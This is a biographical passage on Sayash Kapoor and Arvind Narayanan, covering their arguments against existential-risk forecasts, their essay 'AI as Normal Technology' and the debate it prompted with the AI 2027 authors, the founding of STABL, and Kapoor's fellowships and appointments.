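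Kapoor had told Semafor the month before that the debate about AI's harms was taking place in a "data vacuum", since nobody outside the companies knew how often people asked ChatGPT for medical or legal advice. He therefore wanted AI companies to report on use, and thought they could do something similar to Facebook, which already published quarterly figures on hate speech. The lack of data is a good reason to put these questions to a company with 200 million users, but it doesn't address EleutherAI's complaint about groups that offer no service.

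### Existential risk

In November 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor took the sceptical side in a *Wall Street Journal* debate on whether AI poses an existential risk, meaning a chance of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Narayanan had given their reasons to Semafor that September, calling the case for urgent action a "tower of fallacies". He said that people would direct powerful AI to do harm before any system turned against its programming, and that the proposed remedies would concentrate power in a few companies. Kapoor added that wealthy donors had steered researchers towards the subject. Narayanan also said that making models larger had "basically stopped yielding dividends", a claim that the next three years of progress proved wrong.

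Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make their most detailed argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which considers how a forecaster could justify such a probability to a sceptic. AI has never caused an extinction, so forecasters can't count past cases the way an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids using physics and the record of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technology and government. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgment, and their estimates differ enormously. In a months-long tournament in 2022, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while people with strong forecasting records gave 0.38%.

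A good track record doesn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who knows it too but never goes below 1%. The second exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. If $\epsilon$ is the lowest probability the second forecaster will give, the two differ on only a fraction $\epsilon$ of events, and by very little on each. With the usual logarithmic scoring rule, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows as

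$$N \sim \frac{1}{\epsilon^4}$$

For $\epsilon = 0.01$ that is about a hundred million forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, much as Wang and colleagues do for anyone who wants to use a prediction against someone.

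In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that policymakers can't avoid estimating risk. She noted that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say restrictions would probably increase existential risk, and asked by how much. She argued that words such as "negligible" hide an estimate that would be easier to criticise if it were given as a number. She also argued that changes in a forecast are informative even for events with few precedents. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Metaculus users had raised their estimate of the chance of an invasion from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still contradicting one another.

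The Ukraine forecast was confirmed within weeks, which is impossible for an extinction forecast, so it doesn't show that anyone can tell a 3% risk of extinction from a 0.03% one. Hickman's question about restrictions is harder to answer. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would raise it. A policy that works well when the risk is negligible may also be far too weak if the risk is high.

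In a *WIRED* article later in 2024, "Worry About Misuse of AI, Not Superintelligence", they turned to harms that had already happened. Their examples included lawyers who filed court papers with citations that ChatGPT had invented, and sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift.

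## "AI as Normal Technology", STABL and the Berkeley appointment, 2025 to 2026

Until 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had mostly argued against other people's AI forecasts. On 15 April that year they published their own, a 15,000-word essay titled *AI as Normal Technology*, through the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia. They present it as a worldview and their idea of the median outcome. They give no probabilities, in keeping with their earlier argument that nobody can justify such numbers to a sceptic.

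Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to have effects on a similar scale. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject the idea of it as a separate species or a superintelligence that decides its own future. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up, they wrote that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title but would not have conveyed their disagreement with people who think AI is an exception. A legal scholar who reviewed the essay for Jotwell, an online journal, expected the label to cause "constructive misinterpretation" and thought it could become a catchphrase like "surveillance capitalism".

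### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption begins when a person or firm decides to use a product, and spreads as organizations, laws and habits adapt. They expect transformative effects to take decades, because each stage can only move so fast and a better model does little to speed up the later ones.

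In a hypothetical example, a laboratory trains a model that can follow a conversation between a doctor and a patient, and a software company spends a year building a note-taking program that works with a hospital's records. Doctors then spend months learning where the program makes mistakes. It saves each of them an hour a day, but the hospital can't treat more patients until it has found more nurses and examination rooms and settled who is liable for errors in the notes. If the laboratory released a model twice as good the next morning, the hospital would still be short of nurses and rooms.

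Electrification followed this pattern. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganized the work.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier waves of technology have already captured many of the easy gains, so the tasks AI speeds up are often not the bottlenecks. American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Competition can also cancel out the benefit. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file twice as many motions, lawyers become more productive but their clients are no better off.

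They also disputed the common view that people were adopting AI at record speed. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, but the chart ends there, and ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million a year later.

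Use of reasoning models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a switcher that chose the model automatically. This fits the distinction between a model and a product, but it also shows that a company can remove some barriers with a single update. The figures are also from 2025 or earlier and describe people using chatbots. An agent that completes a whole task may require less learning from its user, although it would not relieve the shortage of nurses.

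Some readers liked the essay more because GPT-5 had disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor said these readers had misunderstood it, since its argument assumes that capabilities will keep improving quickly. Evidence against it would therefore have to show workplaces and institutions changing much faster than they did with earlier technologies, and a laboratory breakthrough would not refute it.

### Resilience and its limits

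The policy half of the essay is based on resilience, for which Narayanan and Kapoor use the definition "the capacity of a system to deal with harm" (quoted in the Austin ML Journal Club's summary, 2025). The main alternative is nonproliferation, keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Suppose a new model is very good at finding security holes in software. Under nonproliferation, a government tries to restrict the model, but the protection fails once a rival builds an equivalent or someone leaks a copy. Under resilience, software companies use the model to find and repair the holes first, and hospitals keep backups to recover from the attacks that still succeed.

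Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In that case, they expect AI to cause harms similar to those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. Restricting AI to a few companies would add to these harms, they argue. They also want governments to fund efforts to reduce uncertainty, so that later decisions depend less on guesses.

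Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, however. A bank may need five years to reorganize around AI, but a thief can use AI to rob it as soon as he has the tool. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the essay's argument about jobs but not the one about safety. He thought that AI's unforeseen dangers justified extraordinary government action, including bans on the release of some products.

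Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They agreed that attackers can skip the slow stages, but said their case on misuse had always depended on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They argue that an intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

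Their main example is nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation has required treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it has partly worked because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI has no equivalent because the core techniques are public and rival states can match the best models within months. They still think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they regard American export controls on chips as a modest measure, though a poor way to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

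Even a few months' delay helps if defenders use it well, so this argument is stronger against relying on nonproliferation alone than against using it at all. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly because institutions are slow to change, but resilience depends on the same institutions to repair the software and prepare the hospitals. They acknowledge in the 2026 essay that "sclerosis" in the federal government has held back investment in resilience, and warn that policymakers who neglect resilience may be forced into the harsher measures.

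### The renamed newsletter and the second book

The response to the essay surprised both authors, who wrote in the guide that it "quickly became the most influential thing either of us had ever done". Three opinion pieces in the *New York Times* discussed it at length within a month, and *The Economist* and *The New Yorker* also covered it.

On 9 September 2025, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan renamed their newsletter from AI Snake Oil to AI as Normal Technology, after their essay. They explained that the AI Snake Oil project had dealt with AI's present and near-term effects, and that they now wanted to spend more time on the medium term. By late 2026 the newsletter had more than 90,000 readers, according to Kapoor's biography page.

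They announced a book-length version when they published the essay in the newsletter in April 2025. In September they planned to finish it in late 2026 for publication in 2027. Kapoor's October 2025 CV listed it as in preparation with Princeton University Press, under the same title as the essay. He still described it as work in progress on his home page in July 2026. His later biography page, which already mentions STABL, lists only *AI Snake Oil* among his books.

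### AI 2027 and recursive self-improvement

Two weeks before "AI as Normal Technology" came out, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The timing was a coincidence, because Narayanan and Kapoor's publication date depended on a Knight Institute symposium, but readers soon treated the two pieces as opposites.

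Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to "AI as Normal Technology" in the AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group's main objection concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. The group expects this to begin within two to ten years and to end with models so capable that any list of things AI can't do becomes irrelevant.

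Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the guide that the important limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A drug developed by a self-improving model would still need a regulator's approval before it could be sold. They added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement happened.

Their answer is strongest where someone can refuse, as a hospital or a regulator can. It is weaker for AI research, which a few companies carry out on their own computers with staff who are eager to use the newest model. The loop could therefore start where barriers to adoption are lowest. The main disagreement is over what the resulting systems could then do to the barriers elsewhere, and evidence from existing systems cannot settle it.

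The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that evolution had never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there was no reason to think they were near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that human intelligence is special because people have mastered their tools, including AI, and not because of biology. They argued that some of the error in any forecast cannot be removed with the available data, and that a trained team with simple software can remove almost all the rest. In chess, by contrast, computers have a decisive advantage because they can do enormous amounts of calculation.

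Researchers could test that prediction by scoring forecasts, but only after both sides agree which tools the human team may use, because a tie would prove little if the humans could consult an advanced AI.

Relations between the camps have been friendly. Kapoor has debated Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and in September 2025 the two sides were drafting a joint statement of what they agreed on. Narayanan and Kapoor credit Kokotajlo with "eerily accurate" technical predictions in a 2021 essay about 2026. They say his predictions about society were mostly wrong about the direction of change, and he conceded this. That record supports their claim that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. It also gives some reason to take his technical forecasts seriously.

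Since then, recursive self-improvement has become more prominent in their work. In the 2025 guide they said that they had barely discussed it because their argument did not depend on it, and that the field was nowhere close to achieving it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still did not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly.

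Narayanan was speaking for himself, and his claim was narrower than the one he and Kapoor had made ten months earlier, when they wrote that their reasoning would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. In November, the two of them and a third colleague made measuring progress towards self-improvement the first item on a new research agenda.

### STABL

The colleague was Rishi Bommasani, a senior research scholar at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and a co-author of Kapoor's papers on open models and transparency. Bommasani was also lead author of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy and helped chair the work on the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. On 10 November 2026 the three announced STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026).

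The founders start from four theses. They consider advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology that could benefit society broadly. They expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress does. They value existing institutions as a source of stability but think those institutions need serious reform. They want many kinds of defence against AI's risks, centred on resilience. Alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, would be only one of them.

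STABL's founders place these views on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and its effects. People at the top left expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. They include many heads of AI companies, but also some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing the technology because they too think it will overpower everything else. People at the bottom right treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want the technology to fit them. The founders put themselves at the top right, with people who take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

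Their example is medicine. People at the top left say superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and those at the bottom right reply that clinical trials take years. To use invented numbers, if finding a drug takes two years and testing it takes eight, making discovery ten times faster shortens the total only from 10 years to 8.2. Halving the trials would save four years, so Kapoor and his colleagues want to study how to make testing faster, including by simulating it on computers, and how to reform the agencies that oversee it.

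That corner of the chart may look better than it is, because both axes measure how seriously people take something, and few would admit to taking either thing lightly. The founders acknowledge that other organizations already work there. The drug example is more persuasive than the chart because it raises a question researchers can investigate.

To study AI self-improvement, the founders plan to regularly give agents long, open-ended research tasks through CRUX, their project for testing AI outside fixed benchmarks. Most existing tests use tasks whose answers a computer can check, and AI has advanced quickly on those. The founders see a widening gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first results, the two case studies from earlier in 2026, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers the agents wrote. This is some evidence that a self-improvement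 loop is not imminent, but companies are quickly replacing the models that were tested.

The founders also have a stake in the answer, because evidence of rapid self-improvement would count against their theory. Outside reviewers and repeated tests are reasonable protection against bias. Among other things, the founders plan to measure particular benefits and harms of AI, study how it disrupts work, and propose ways to strengthen institutions.

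### Audrey Watters and the word "normal"

Thirteen days after STABL's launch, Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, criticized the essay on different grounds. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk for a California State University series on AI in education, she agreed that people who predict human extinction exaggerate what AI can do and underestimate society's ability to respond. But she argued that calling AI normal also presents technology as moving in one inevitable direction, called progress, to which the public can only adapt.

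Watters wants people to ask who has power over the technology. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied industrial automation in post-war America and argued that engineers tend to serve the interests of owners and government agencies, whose support they need in order to work. She also asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal". She thinks AI still doesn't work as advertised, so perhaps society has just become used to the deception.

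Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered parts of Watters's criticism. They reject technological determinism in the essay and write that people and institutions can steer AI at many points. Watters says they treat AI as one more "mundane" technology, but they had expressly denied this in the guide. The change from "snake oil" is also smaller than she suggests. As she notes, their book applied the term only to AI that doesn't work as advertised, and by late 2026 a great deal of AI did work.

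Watters's point about power is harder to answer, and it resembles the *New Republic* reviewer's complaint about *AI Snake Oil*. Saying that institutions will shape AI does not settle who controls those institutions. The STABL founders complain in their announcement that defending the status quo for its own sake obstructs "technology-enabled societal progress", and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example. They assume that the change is progress, which Watters questions. A taxi driver might accept that the cars are safer and still object to who keeps the fares. Watters also has no obvious place on the chart, because she wants to reject the claims made for the technology without defending institutions as they are.

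### Fellowships, honours and current posts

Two fellowships supported Kapoor while he and Narayanan developed these ideas. For 2024–25 he held a $60,000 Laurance S. Rockefeller Graduate Prize Fellowship from Princeton's University Center for Human Values. According to his October 2025 CV, he was the first computer scientist in 20 years to receive one. In January 2025 he received a $130,000 senior fellowship from Mozilla. The Mozilla Foundation describes his project as a series of essays on AI as normal technology and a conference on the subject. Both fellowships had ended by July 2026.

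Kapoor's CV also lists him among the 100 or so experts who wrote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a survey of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the report, and Kapoor worked on it with researchers who are much more worried about catastrophe than he is. In 2026 MIT Technology Review named him one of its Innovators Under 35, according to his biography page.

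He is a founder of STABL, which launched in November 2026. According to his home page, he will start as an assistant professor at Berkeley's School of Information in fall 2027, and he is already inviting prospective doctoral students to get in touch.
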